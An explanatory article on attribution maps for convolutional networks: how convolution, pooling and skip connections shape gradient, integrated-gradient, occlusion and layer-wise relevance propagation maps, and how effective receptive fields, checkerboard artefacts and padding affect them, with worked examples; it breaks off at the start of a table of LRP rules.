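# Relevance Propagation and Receptive Fields in Convolutional Networks' Attribution Maps

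## Convolutional networks and attribution maps

A convolutional neural network turns a grid of numbers, usually the pixels of an image, into an output by applying small learned filters at every position of the grid, one layer after another. Researchers used such networks to recognise handwritten characters in the 1990s, and the networks became the usual tool for image classification after one beat all earlier methods in the 2012 ImageNet recognition contest.

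An attribution map scores each input location for its part in one chosen output of the network. Software usually displays the map as a heatmap over the image. If the output is the score for "dog", the dog's muzzle might be bright and the lawn dark. People use these maps to check whether a classifier relies on the object or on something else in the image, and to study what the filters inside a network respond to. Both uses need care because "part in the output" has several meanings, and because a map's shape depends on the network's architecture as well as the image.

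### From pixels to a class score

The teaching tool *CNN 101* (2020) explains convolutional networks using Tiny VGG, a small network that sorts images into ten classes. The example here is a version that takes colour images of 64 by 64 pixels and has four convolutional layers of ten filters each, with a pooling layer after every second convolutional layer. The input has three channels (red, green and blue), so each location holds three numbers. A unit is one of these numbers, the value of one channel at one location. The numbers that later layers compute are also called units.

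A filter, or kernel, is a small grid of weights. The network lays it over a patch of the input, multiplies each weight by the value beneath it and adds up the products, then moves the filter along and repeats the calculation. *Convolutions for Images*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, uses a 3×3 input with the values 0 to 8 in reading order and a 2×2 filter with the weights 0, 1, 2 and 3. In the top left corner, the filter covers the values 0, 1, 3 and 4, which gives 0·0 + 1·1 + 2·3 + 3·4 = 19. The other three positions give 25, 37 and 43. These four numbers make up a feature map, the grid of values that one filter produces at one layer.

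When the input has several channels, the filter has a separate grid of weights for each of them, and the network adds the results together. Dive into Deep Learning's *Multiple Input and Multiple Output Channels* gives the example above a second channel that adds 37 in the top left corner, so the total there becomes 56. A constant, the bias, completes the sum. For filter $k$ at location $(i,j)$ the whole operation is

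$$z_k(i,j) = b_k + \sum_c \sum_{u,v} w_{k,c}(u,v)\, x_c(i+u,\, j+v),$$

where $c$ runs over the input channels and $(u,v)$ over the positions inside the filter.

The weights in this formula do not depend on $i$ and $j$, a property called weight sharing. The first layer of Tiny VGG has ten filters, each with 27 weights and a bias, so it needs only 280 parameters, whereas a layer with a separate weight for every pair of input and output units would need about 472 million. Dumoulin and Visin (2016) add in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* that a convolution is sparse, since only a few input units contribute to any one output unit. Weight sharing matters for attribution mainly because it makes a filter respond the same way to the same pattern wherever the pattern lies, except near the borders.

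A filter's weights determine the pattern it detects. A filter with the weights 1 and −1 side by side outputs zero wherever two neighbouring pixels are equal. *Dive into Deep Learning* applies this filter to an image of a black band between white margins, and it outputs 1 at the edge from white to black and −1 at the edge from black to white. Most networks then apply a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces $z$ by $\max(0,z)$. This keeps the 1 and changes the −1 to zero, so the filter now detects only edges from white to black. In practice, training sets the weights. According to *CNN Explainer* (Wang, Turko and colleagues, 2020), early layers usually pick out simple features such as edges, and later layers pick out more complex ones such as car headlights.

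Training makes the channels useful together, so "edge" may correspond to a direction in channel space, meaning a weighted combination of several channels. The textbook therefore warns against reading each channel as the detector of one nameable thing.

Two settings control where the filter goes. Stride is the distance between one position of the filter and the next, and padding is a border of extra values, usually zeros, around the input. With input width $i$, filter width $k$, padding $p$ on each side and stride $s$, the output has width

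$$o = \left\lfloor \frac{i + 2p - k}{s} \right\rfloor + 1.$$

A 3×3 filter with a padding of 1 keeps an 8×8 input at 8×8 when the stride is 1, and reduces it to 4×4 when the stride is 2. Tiny VGG has no padding and a stride of 1, so its first two layers shrink the image from 64 to 62 and then to 60 units across.

Image borders can leave marks on an attribution map that are unrelated to the image's content. According to Dive into Deep Learning's *Padding, Stride, and Dilation*, a 5×5 filter without padding covers an interior pixel in 25 of its positions and a corner pixel in one, so the corner has far fewer routes to the output. Zero padding can put a dark frame around a uniform image. If every pixel and every filter weight is 1, a 3×3 filter outputs 9 in the interior, 6 along the edges and 4 in the corners.

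A pooling layer also slides a window over each feature map, but it has no weights. Max pooling outputs the largest value in the window, and average pooling outputs the mean. Tiny VGG uses max pooling over 2×2 windows that do not overlap, which halves the width from 60 to 30. Two more convolutional layers reduce the width to 28 and then 26, and a second pooling layer reduces it to 13. Dumoulin and Visin note that pooling makes a network invariant to small shifts of the input. The choice of pooling affects attribution because every unit in the window contributes equally to an average, while only the largest unit determines the output of max pooling, and the others have no influence until one of them exceeds it.

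Tiny VGG passes everything through every layer. Many deeper networks, such as ResNets, also have skip connections. A skip connection carries the input $x$ of a group of layers past them and adds it to their output $F(x)$, so the next layer receives $x + F(x)$. A pixel can then affect the output through paths of different lengths, and a method that works backwards layer by layer has to divide its score between the paths at each addition.

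After the second pooling layer, Tiny VGG has ten feature maps of 13 by 13 units. It unrolls them into a list of 1,690 numbers, a step that most tutorial diagrams leave out, according to *CNN 101*. For each class, it then computes a weighted sum of the list plus a bias, which gives the class score, or logit. These weights are not shared across locations. The logit for "boat" has a separate weight for each feature at each location, so a given feature can count for more at the bottom of the image than at the top. Other networks average each feature map over all its locations before computing class scores, so they cannot weight a feature differently by location.

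A final softmax function converts the ten logits into positive probabilities that sum to one. Attribution methods mostly explain the logit rather than the probability, because the probability of "boat" also rises when the logit for "car" falls.

### What a score can mean

A current definition comes from Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey that sorts the methods by their mathematical assumptions. Let $f$ be the logit, $x$ the input and $x'$ a baseline, a reference input that stands for the absence of information. An attribution is a list of signed numbers $\phi_i$, one for each input value, and a method is additive if it aims at completeness:

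$$\sum_i \phi_i = f(x) - f(x').$$

For the 64×64 colour image the list has 12,288 entries, and adding the three entries at each location turns it into a map.

Many published heatmaps do not meet this definition, so it helps to sort scores by the quantity they measure. Sensitivity is how much the output changes when the value at a location changes very slightly. Contribution is the share of the output's actual value that a method assigns to the location. The removal effect is the change in the output when uninformative content replaces the location or a region around it.

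Sensitivity is the gradient,

$$s_i(x) = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i},$$

often with the sign dropped. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) used it to draw image-specific class saliency maps, an early kind of attribution map, and one backward pass through the network is enough to compute it. The gradient describes the immediate neighbourhood of the input and nothing further off. Suppose $f(x) = \min(x, 1)$ and $x = 3$. The gradient is zero, since the function is flat there, yet setting $x$ to zero would take the output from 1 to 0.

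The cheapest estimate of contribution multiplies the gradient by the input:

$$\phi_i(x) = x_i\, \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

If $f$ is a weighted sum, multiplying the gradient by the input recovers each term exactly. Sarpong and Commey write that the method satisfies completeness only for linear functions, which is too strict. A network of convolutions, ReLUs and max pooling without biases doubles its output when the input doubles. For every function that scales in this way, the products add up to $f(x)$ wherever the gradient exists. Biases break this equality. For example, $\max(0, x-1)$ outputs 2 at $x = 3$, but the gradient times the input is 3.

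Integrated gradients repairs this by collecting gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x; x') = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

In practice, a program approximates the integral with a sum over about 20 to 300 steps. Completeness follows from the chain rule. At each point on the line, the terms for all the inputs add up to the rate at which $f$ is changing, and integrating that rate gives the total change, $f(x) - f(x')$. For $\min(x,1)$ with a baseline of 0 and an input of 3, the gradient is 1 on the first third of the line and 0 afterwards, so the contribution is 3 × 1/3 = 1, which is the whole output.

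The drawback is that the scores depend on the baseline. With a black image as the baseline, the factor $x_i - x'_i$ is zero for every black pixel, so the black pupil of an eye gets a score of zero however much the network relies on it. With a grey baseline, pixels of that grey get a score of zero instead.

Occlusion measures the removal effect directly. A program covers a patch $p$ of the image with a reference value, runs the network again and records

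$$\phi_p(x) = f(x) - f(x \text{ with } p \text{ replaced}),$$

then slides the patch to the next position. An 8×8 patch that moves four pixels at a time over a 64×64 image takes 15 × 15 = 225 runs. The method goes back to Zeiler and Fergus, in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), who called it a sensitivity analysis, although it involves no gradient and the change it makes is anything but small. Its weak point is the replacement. A grey square has four sharp edges of its own, the filters respond to them, and the network may never have met such an image in training, so part of the measured change can come from the square and not from the loss of what it covers.

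A function of two inputs is enough to distinguish the three quantities. Let $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$, with $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 2$, so the output is 6.

| Quantity | Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Gradient | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Contribution | Gradient times input | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Contribution | Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 0) | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Removal effect | Each input set to 0 in turn | 6 | 6 | 12 |

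For the product $x_1x_2$ at (3, 2), the gradient ranks $x_2$ first, while integrated gradients from a baseline of (0, 0) divides the output equally. Setting either input to zero reduces the output from 6 to 0, so the two removal effects add up to twice the output. Gradient times input also counts the output twice, because scaling both inputs together does not scale their product in proportion. If the baseline is (3, 0), where $x_1$ already has its final value, integrated gradients gives 0 to $x_1$ and all 6 to $x_2$. Sarpong and Commey work through the same function at (1, 1) and regard the results from different baselines as equally valid because each baseline defines a different comparison.

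Max pooling creates a similar gap in real networks between an input's attributed contribution and the effect of removing it. For $\max(x_1, x_2)$ with $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 2$, integrated gradients from a zero baseline assigns the entire output of 3 to $x_1$ and nothing to $x_2$. Yet removing $x_1$ lowers the output only to 2, because $x_2$ becomes the maximum. Similarly, if an image shows two eyes, a contribution map can assign all of a unit's score to one eye even though covering that eye would hardly change the unit's value.

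The survey traces such differences to five choices built into every method, explicitly or implicitly: how to define the absence of a feature, which reference to compare with, which path to follow from the reference to the input, how to perturb the input, and which quantity to conserve on the way back through the layers. The last choice defines layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a family of rules that divide an output's value among the units of each earlier layer until they reach the input. Sarpong and Commey conclude that a disagreement between two methods is informative about the network only to the extent that the methods share these choices. This is slightly too strong. For $\min(x,1)$, a gradient of zero and a contribution of 1 together show that the function has levelled off, provided the reader knows which quantity each number measures.

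Some of the score in a map may fall on receptive-field context. This is input that could affect a unit but lies outside the feature the unit detects, such as the cheek around the eye for an eye detector. Object context is the part of an image outside the object the network has to recognise, such as the water around a boat.

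## The receptive field and the part of it that matters

The theoretical receptive field of a unit consists of all the input locations that could affect it, given the architecture. For a unit in the first layer, it is the patch under the filter. A unit in the second layer takes input from a patch of first-layer units, each of which takes input from a patch of the image, so the field widens from layer to layer. Some designers keep the field small so that each location's evidence stays local, but in the usual ResNets for image classification it is wider than the image.

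For layers with kernel widths $k_l$ and strides $s_l$, the field of a unit in layer $L$ has the width

$$r_L = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1) \prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i.$$

A unit's receptive field starts at one pixel, and each layer with a kernel of width $k$ widens it by $k-1$ times the product of the earlier layers' strides. Three layers with 3-wide kernels and a stride of 1 give a field 1 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 7 pixels wide. If the first layer has a stride of 2, the other two layers add 4 pixels each and the field is 11 pixels wide. Pooling layers widen the field by the same rule. In Tiny VGG, a unit after the second pooling layer has a field 16 pixels wide, in an image 64 pixels wide.

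*Higher Resolution, Better Generalization* does this sum layer by layer for Impala, a convolutional network common in reinforcement learning.

In this 2026 paper, the first 3-wide convolution covers 3 pixels, and a 3-wide max pooling with a stride of 2 extends that to 5. Each further 3-wide convolution adds 4, which gives 9 and then 13. ResNet-50 follows the same pattern on a larger scale, with a 7-wide convolution and a pooling layer followed by four stages of blocks. Each stage after the first starts with a stride of 2. The receptive field is 11 pixels wide before the first stage and 35, 91, 267 and 427 pixels wide at the ends of the four stages, while the usual input is only 224 pixels wide.

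### Counting paths

The size formula counts every location in the field equally. In *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, a NIPS 2016 paper, Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) showed that some locations influence a unit far more than others. They defined the effective receptive field as the region of inputs with a non-negligible impact on a unit, and they measured impact by the gradient. To compute the gradient at the input, a program sets the gradient to 1 at one output unit and to 0 at all the others, then runs the usual backward pass. In most networks this gradient depends on the input, so they averaged it over many inputs.

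Take a one-dimensional network with one channel, no ReLUs and every weight equal to 1. The gradient at an input is then the number of paths from that input to the output unit. One 3-wide layer gives the counts 1, 1, 1. A second layer adds up three shifted copies of these, which makes 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, and a third layer makes

$$1,\; 3,\; 6,\; 7,\; 6,\; 3,\; 1.$$

Each of the two outermost inputs has only one path to the output, through the outermost weight of every kernel, while the middle input has seven. The middle three inputs together have 19 of the 27 paths, or 70%. On an image, the counts for rows and columns multiply, so the central 3×3 block of the 7×7 field has $(19/27)^2$ of the paths, or about half, and each corner has one in 729.

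With more layers the counts approach a bell curve. Dividing them by 27 turns them into probabilities. A path takes three steps of −1, 0 or +1, each equally likely, and the value at a location is the chance that the steps add up to it. By the central limit theorem, the sum of many independent steps approaches a Gaussian distribution. A single step with a uniform kernel of width $k$ has a variance of $(k^2-1)/12$, and the variances of independent steps add, so after $n$ layers the standard deviation is

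$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{n(k^2-1)}{12}}.$$

Luo and colleagues take $\sigma$ as roughly the radius of the effective field. This radius grows with the square root of depth, while the theoretical field grows in proportion to depth. With 30 layers of 3-wide kernels, the band within two standard deviations of the centre is 18 pixels wide, or 29% of the theoretical field's width of 61. With 120 layers, the band is 36 pixels wide, or 15% of the theoretical field's width of 241.

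Real weights are neither equal nor all positive. For positive weights, the argument still holds with a different variance per step. For random weights with a mean of zero, the average gradient is zero everywhere, but its variance spreads backwards through the layers exactly as the path counts do. A ReLU multiplies each step by 1 if the unit is active and by 0 if it is not. Luo and colleagues assume that these switches are independent of the weights and of the gradient from above, so the ReLUs contribute only a constant factor. They also assume that all layers share the same weights, or at least the same weight variance up to a constant. These assumptions hold less well after training, because a trained filter is active on particular patterns and its weights depend on those of its neighbours. The formula therefore describes a plain network well at the start of training but much less accurately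 afterwards.

Donier (2019), in *Capacity allocation through neural network layers*, derived the same square-root growth for capacity, the number of a model's independent parameters that serve a given part of the input. Traced backwards from one unit through a deep residual network, capacity diffuses into a Gaussian whose width grows with the square root of the number of layers. The derivation assumes independent inputs and an activation function that gives unrelated outputs for nearby values, which a ReLU does not. Donier describes the assumptions as very similar to those of the gradient analysis, so the agreement is weaker support than a result from independent assumptions would be.

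In artificial networks with 3-wide kernels, Luo and colleagues found that the effective field grew as depth to the power 0.56, and that its ratio to the theoretical field fell as depth to the power −0.43. The theory gives exponents of 0.5 and −0.5. The two fits are nearly equivalent because the theoretical field grows in proportion to depth.

Strides widen the field faster than depth does. In a network of 15 convolutional layers, replacing three with stride-2 layers enlarged the effective field considerably, as did replacing them with dilated convolutions, which spread a kernel's weights apart and skip the inputs in between. Luo, Li and colleagues (2016) note in *Supplementary Material for Understanding the Effective Receptive Field* that the mathematics is the same in both cases, because convolutions after a stride act like dilated convolutions on the original grid. Each later step covers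 more pixels, so each layer's variance is multiplied by the square of the product of the earlier strides. The bell shape then takes many more layers to appear.

Skip connections narrow the effective receptive field. A ResNet with $D$ blocks has $2^D$ paths, since a path can go through each block's layers or skip them. With 16 blocks there are 65,536 paths, of which one passes through every block and 12,870 pass through exactly eight. Luo and colleagues point out that the most common paths use half the layers, and the field of these paths is about 71% ($1/\sqrt{2}$) as wide as that of the longest path. They give no formula for the whole network, but if all paths carry equal weight, its field is also 71% as wide, because the variance of a mixture of bell curves with the same centre is the average of their variances.

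### Sizes in trained networks

Luo and colleagues found that the effective field grew during training in two ResNets. The first, trained to label every region of the street scenes in the CamVid dataset, had a theoretical field 505 pixels wide. Its effective field grew from about 100 pixels in diameter to about 150, which is still only 7% of the theoretical area. The second, trained on the small images of CIFAR-10, had a theoretical field 74 pixels wide, but its effective field never filled the 32-pixel image.

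Kim, Choi and colleagues (2021) made a larger comparison in *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field*, using ResNets and related networks with published ImageNet weights. They computed the gradient of the central location in the last feature map, averaged over channels. They kept the positive values, averaged them over a dataset of bird photographs and fitted a two-dimensional Gaussian. The table compares their fits with path counting, which here applies the variance formula with strides to each architecture and leaves out the skip connections.

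| Network | Theoretical width | σ from path counting | Fitted σ (horizontal / vertical) | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 435 | 54 | 77 / 74 | 69.8% |
| ResNet-34 | 899 | 77 | 96 / 97 | 73.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 427 | 51 | 65 / 62 | 76.1% |
| ResNet-101 | 971 | 74 | 60 / 61 | 77.4% |
| ResNet-152 | 1451 | 89 | 61 / 59 | 78.3% |
| Wide-ResNet-50-2 | 427 | 51 | 58 / 61 | 78.5% |
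| ResNeXt-101 | 971 | 74 | 78 / 77 | 79.3% |

From ResNet-50 to ResNet-152, the theoretical field more than triples, while the fitted standard deviation stays near 60 pixels. Kim and colleagues conclude that the effective field saturates, contrary to the square-root rule. The rule ranks the three shallowest networks correctly. ResNet-34 has a much wider field than ResNet-50 because each of its 16 blocks contains two 3-wide convolutions, whereas a ResNet-50 block has one, and two 1-wide convolutions that add no width. But the rule wrongly predicts that the extra blocks in ResNet-101 and ResNet-152 widen the effective field. One plausible reason they don't is that each extra block changes its input only slightly, so most of the gradient travels along the skip connections.

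Image size probably plays some part as well. With a standard deviation of 60, the edge of a 224-pixel image lies less than two standard deviations from the centre, so the image cuts off the tails. This cannot be the whole explanation, since the same procedure gave 97 for ResNet-34. Sixty is not a general ceiling either, since ResNeXt-101, which splits its channels into groups, has the same theoretical field as ResNet-101 but an effective field more than a quarter wider. After Kim and colleagues trained the networks further on Caltech-101, a dataset of object photographs, the effective fields measured on its test images fell to about 66 for ResNeXt-101 and about 80 for ResNet-34.

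Neither measure of size tracks accuracy. Wide-ResNet-50-2, a version of ResNet-50 with more channels, is slightly more accurate than ResNet-152, though its theoretical field is less than a third as large. ResNet-34 has the widest effective field in the table and the second-lowest accuracy.

Within a single network, the effective field does grow from stage to stage. Lee, Lee and Kang (2026), in *Context-Guided Semantic Alignment for Feature Fusion Networks*, measured ResNet-50 on all 5,000 validation images of COCO, a standard object detection dataset. The effective field's standard deviation grew by an average factor of 2.29 between neighbouring stages, which they regard as close to the stride of 2 between stages. The theoretical field grows at a similar pace, from 35 to 427 pixels over the same stages, a geometric mean factor of 2.3 per stage.

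The data can also limit the size of the effective field. Lan, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable data-driven modeling of microstructure evolution by learning local dependency*, trained convolutional networks to predict how the crystal grains in a metal grow, using physical simulations in which each point depends only on its surroundings. One network had a theoretical field 35 pixels wide and an effective field with an average diameter of 12.3 pixels, or 9.7% of the theoretical field's area. They then trained increasingly deep networks to predict 10, 100 or 1,000 simulation steps ahead. In each case the effective field approached a limit, which was higher for longer predictions, over which changes travel further. Prediction error fell steeply until the effective field reached its limit and slowly after that. In a network that also received the temperature, the effective field was wider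 where the metal was hotter and grain boundaries moved faster.

These experiments suggest that adding layers can stop widening the field because the task requires no information from further away. It is unclear whether this applies to ResNets on photographs, because nobody knows the true range of dependence there. A small effective field can also reflect what an architecture can easily learn. *Revisiting Neural Processes via Fourier Transform and Volterra Series* (2026) measured the share of squared sensitivity close to the point of prediction in several networks that infer a function from scattered observations. One of them, SConvCNP, can connect all locations to one another, yet its effective field remained local after training.

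### Larger kernels

Kernel size affects the width formula more than depth does. Fifteen 3-wide layers and a single 31-wide layer have the same theoretical field of 31, but with uniform weights the standard deviation is 3.2 for the stack and 8.9 for the single layer. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2022) used this argument in *Scaling Up Your Kernels to 31x31* to design RepLKNet, which has kernels up to 31 wide. They also suspected that ResNets behave like collections of shallower networks, which would explain why adding depth widens the effective field so little.

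A comparison of the fields used 50 ImageNet images enlarged to 1,024 pixels, with every pixel scored for its influence on the centre of the last feature map. Half of the total score lay in a central region covering 3.2% of the image for ResNet-101, 3.9% for ResNet-152 and 43.2% for RepLKNet-31. The region containing 99% of the score covered 22.4%, 34.4% and 98.6% of the image, respectively. The 51 extra layers of ResNet-152 thus extend the faint outer part of the field more than its core.

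The benefit of a larger receptive field depends on the task. When Ding and colleagues increased the width of RepLKNet's kernels from 3 to 31, ImageNet accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.1%, with nearly all of the gain reached by a width of 13. On ADE20K, where the network labels every pixel of a scene, the average overlap with the correct regions rose from 46.1% to 49.2% and was still improving beyond 13. This fits Kim and colleagues' finding that field size is a poor guide to classification accuracy. However, these results don't isolate the effect of field size, because larger kernels also add parameters and made the network rely more on shape and less on texture.

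*PeLK* (2024) used kernels up to 151 wide and attributes its strong results to the larger effective field. Its own comparison of kernel sizes gives little support for this among the largest kernels. On 224-pixel images, accuracy was 81.6% with a largest kernel of 51 or 101, and 81.2% with 151. On 384-pixel images, 101 did best, by 0.2 to 0.3 points. More recent designs use smaller kernels. *UniConvNet* (2025) combines kernels of 7, 9 and 11 and tries to widen the field while preserving its bell shape.

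A network can develop a wider effective field without larger kernels. *Are Large Kernels Better Teachers than Transformers for ConvNets?* (2023) used distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher. A student with 7-wide kernels developed a larger and denser effective field when its teacher had 51-wide kernels than when its teacher was a transformer, a type of network that relates distant locations directly. The student's architecture was the same in both cases, so the difference came from training.

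### Weak pixels and image borders

The fitted Gaussians conceal a finer pattern. Kim and colleagues found a checkerboard of strong and weak pixels inside the effective fields of ResNets, and also in the average gradient of the final output. It arises where an odd-sized kernel moves with a stride of 2. The three-layer example with a stride of 2 in the first layer has these path counts:

$$1,\; 1,\; 3,\; 2,\; 5,\; 3,\; 5,\; 2,\; 3,\; 1,\; 1.$$

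When a 3-wide kernel has a stride of 2, its neighbouring positions overlap by one input, so every other input feeds two units and the rest feed one. The centre of the field has only 3 paths, while the inputs beside it have 5. On an image, the centre pixel has 9 paths and its diagonal neighbours have 25. With a 4-wide kernel in the first layer, the one-dimensional counts become 1, 1, 3, 3, 5, 5, 5, 5, 3, 3, 1, 1 and the alternation disappears. ResNets contain several layers with 3-wide kernels and a stride of 2, and some of their skip connections use a 1-wide kernel with a stride of 2, which uses only one location in four.

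Kim and colleagues removed the checkerboard by adding a row and a column of zeros to the odd-sized kernels, which made them even-sized, and then training the networks further. Accuracy on Caltech-101 fell by 0.8 to 1.2 points in the three networks they report, so the weak pixels do no harm in ordinary classification and may even help. The even-sized kernels did better on a different task, in which the networks had to tell whether an 8×8 patch at a random place in an image was black or red. With them, ResNet-101 passed 90% accuracy after an average of 10 rounds of training, compared with 28 for the original.

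Because of the checkerboard, two neighbouring pixels can get very different gradients for reasons unrelated to the image. Kim and colleagues warn that gradient-based attribution maps inherit this pattern. Such a map can correctly show which pixels the output is sensitive to but still poorly indicate which parts of the image matter.

Borders distort the field on a larger scale. In *Mind the Pad*, Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) set every weight in a network to 1 and counted the paths from each pixel to all units of the last convolutional layer. Corner pixels have fewer paths than interior ones, and zero padding reduces this gap but does not remove it. With a 3×3 kernel and a border one pixel wide, a corner pixel takes part in four operations per layer and an interior pixel in nine. The gap widens with each layer. In one dimension, a pixel at the edge of a zero-padded input has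 2/3 as many paths as an interior pixel after one 3-wide layer, 5/9 after two and 13/27 after three. In an image, a corner pixel has (13/27)², or 23%, as many after three layers.

Zero padding can also be lopsided. A 3-wide kernel with a stride of 2 and one pixel of padding on each side never reaches the padding on the right when the input width is even. This happens in ResNets on 224-pixel images at all five layers that reduce the resolution. Alsallakh and colleagues found that it made some of the learned filters visibly asymmetric. Enlarging the images to 225 pixels, without adding image content, made the filters more symmetric and raised ImageNet accuracy by 0.3 to 0.6 points in five networks.

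In one traffic-light detector, padding produced line-shaped artefacts in the feature maps, and a clearly visible traffic light on one of these lines received a detection score of 7%. When Alsallakh and colleagues shifted the image up or down, the detector found the light with a high score. Padding that mirrors the image at its border gives every pixel the same number of paths. A detector with this padding could find lights in the former blind spots, and retraining it raised average precision from 49.6% to 57% at the usual overlap threshold.

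Border effects also extend into the interior of the image. *Position, Padding and Predictions* (2021) compared networks with and without zero padding and found that removing the padding also blurred the responses to the centre of the image. This is unsurprising in a deep network, since a theoretical receptive field of 427 pixels extends past the border of a 224-pixel image from every location.

### An average over inputs

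An effective receptive field averages a unit's sensitivity over many inputs, and this average can look quite unlike the sensitivity for any single input. For example, if a unit outputs $\max(x_1, x_2)$, and $x_1$ and $x_2$ are each the larger value half of the time, its average sensitivity to each is 1/2. But when $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 2$, the gradient is 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$. Similarly, a smooth bell curve over an image can be the sum of many sparse, irregular gradients. Kim and colleagues report that the gradient from a single image is sparse and depends on the image.

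In the metal-grain networks, Lan and colleagues found nearly identical, compact patterns of sensitivity for points inside a grain, narrow patterns along the boundary for points between two grains, and broader, more scattered patterns for points where several grains meet. The average diameter of 12.3 pixels includes all three kinds of point.

Even the gradient for a single input can be zero at the feature that activated the unit, as it is for $\min(x, 1)$ at $x = 3$. Finding what drove a unit on a particular image requires an attribution map of that unit for that image, called its instance-specific receptive field, computed with a method that divides the unit's actual value among the inputs.

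## How relevance is passed back through a convolutional network

*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). Propagation usually starts from a class logit. Starting from a unit inside the network gives that unit's instance-specific receptive field. The rules for dividing a unit's value among its inputs differ mainly in how they treat negative evidence.

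### The basic rule

Let $a_j$ be the value of unit $j$ in the lower layer and $w_{jk}$ the weight that connects it to unit $k$ in the upper layer. In the forward pass, unit $j$ contributes $z_{jk} = a_j w_{jk}$ to unit $k$, which adds up its contributions and its bias and applies a ReLU to the total. The basic rule, or LRP-0, sends relevance back in the same proportions:

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{z_{jk}}{z_k}\, R_k, \qquad z_k = b_k + \sum_j z_{jk}.$$

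If two lower units contribute 3 and 1 to an upper unit's total of 4, the first receives three quarters of the upper unit's relevance and the second one quarter. A lower unit usually feeds several upper units, and its relevance is the sum of what they send back. The ReLU passes relevance through unchanged.

Without biases, the shares $z_{jk}/z_k$ of each upper unit add up to 1, so the total relevance in every layer equals the output $f(x)$. This property, called conservation, makes sums over regions meaningful. For example, if the logit is 8 and the pixels of a dog have a total relevance of 6, the map attributes three quarters of the logit to the dog.

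Conservation alone hardly restricts the map. Bach and colleagues define LRP by this constraint and point out that many different rules satisfy it. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Montavon, Bach and colleagues, 2015) gives two useless maps that also add up to the output. One gives every pixel an equal share, and the other gives everything to the first pixel. A map is informative only if the proportions in which relevance is divided at each step reflect what the network computed.

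### Five inputs and two layers

A small example network has five inputs in a row, with the values (4, 0, 1, 0, 0), and two layers, each with one 3-wide filter. All weights are 1, and there are no biases or padding. The hidden units have the values 4 + 0 + 1 = 5, 0 + 1 + 0 = 1 and 1 + 0 + 0 = 1, and the output is 5 + 1 + 1 = 7.

The basic rule starts with a relevance of 7 at the output. The hidden units contributed 5, 1 and 1 to the output, so these are their relevances. The first hidden unit's 5 came from the first input, which contributed 4, and the third input, which contributed 1. The other two hidden units' values of 1 each came entirely from the third input. The third input therefore receives 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, and the map is (4, 0, 3, 0, 0).

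The flat rule ignores the values and divides each unit's relevance equally among its inputs. Each hidden unit receives 7/3 and passes 7/9 to each of the three inputs beneath it. The first input lies under one hidden unit, the second under two and the third under all three.

| Map | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 | Input 5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input values | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
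| Basic rule | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Flat rule | 7/9 | 14/9 | 21/9 | 14/9 | 7/9 | 7 |
| Gradient | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 9 |

Reversing the input to (0, 0, 1, 0, 4) leaves the output at 7. The basic rule's map moves with the feature, changing to (0, 0, 3, 0, 4), while the flat rule's map and the gradient stay the same. The architecture determines the shape of these two maps, because in this network they depend on the input only through the size of the output. Both are proportional to the number of paths from each input to the output, so in a deep stack of such layers they would show the bell curve of the effective receptive field for every image.

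Under the basic rule, relevance still depends partly on the architecture. The third input has a quarter of the first input's value but three quarters of the first input's relevance, because it reaches the output along three paths and the first input along only one.

### When LRP equals gradient times input

In the five-input example, multiplying the gradient by the input also gives (4, 0, 3, 0, 0). This holds for every ReLU network if the basic rule applies in all layers and $z_k$ includes the bias. Suppose that each upper unit already has the relevance $R_k = a_k\, \partial f/\partial a_k$, as the output does, since its derivative with respect to itself is 1. An active unit has $a_k = z_k$, so the division by $z_k$ cancels, and an inactive unit has no relevance to pass on. This leaves

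$$R_j = a_j \sum_{k\ \text{active}} w_{jk}\, \frac{\partial f}{\partial a_k} = a_j\, \frac{\partial f}{\partial a_j},$$

and the argument repeats one layer down. It also covers max pooling if the largest unit receives everything, and average pooling and skip connections if each term of the sum receives its signed share.

Leaving the bias out of $z_k$ breaks the equality between the basic rule and gradient times input. For example, $\max(0, x-1)$ outputs 2 at $x = 3$. Gradient times input assigns 3 to $x$, and so does the basic rule with the bias included, which assigns the remaining −1 to the bias. If the rule divides by the contributions of the inputs alone, $x$ receives 2. Publications differ on whether to include the bias, so two programs that both implement "LRP-0" can produce different maps.

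The equality explains why the basic rule works poorly in deep networks. Their gradients can change abruptly between nearly identical inputs, which is called gradient shattering, and multiplying them by the pixel values does not smooth them. Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019) note in *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* that the basic rule does well in small networks such as LeNet-5 but gives overly complex maps in deeper ones. Its maps also show the checkerboard pattern that strided kernels leave in gradients.

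### Rules for noise and negative evidence

The other rules change each input's share of the relevance. Samek, Arras and colleagues list the common ones in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*. To compare them, we can use a unit whose three inputs have the values 2, 1 and 1 and the weights 2, 2 and −5. The contributions are 4, 2 and −5, so the output is 1, and we set the unit's relevance to 1 as well. A superscript plus or minus keeps only the positive or negative part of a number.

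| Rule | Share of input $j$ | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
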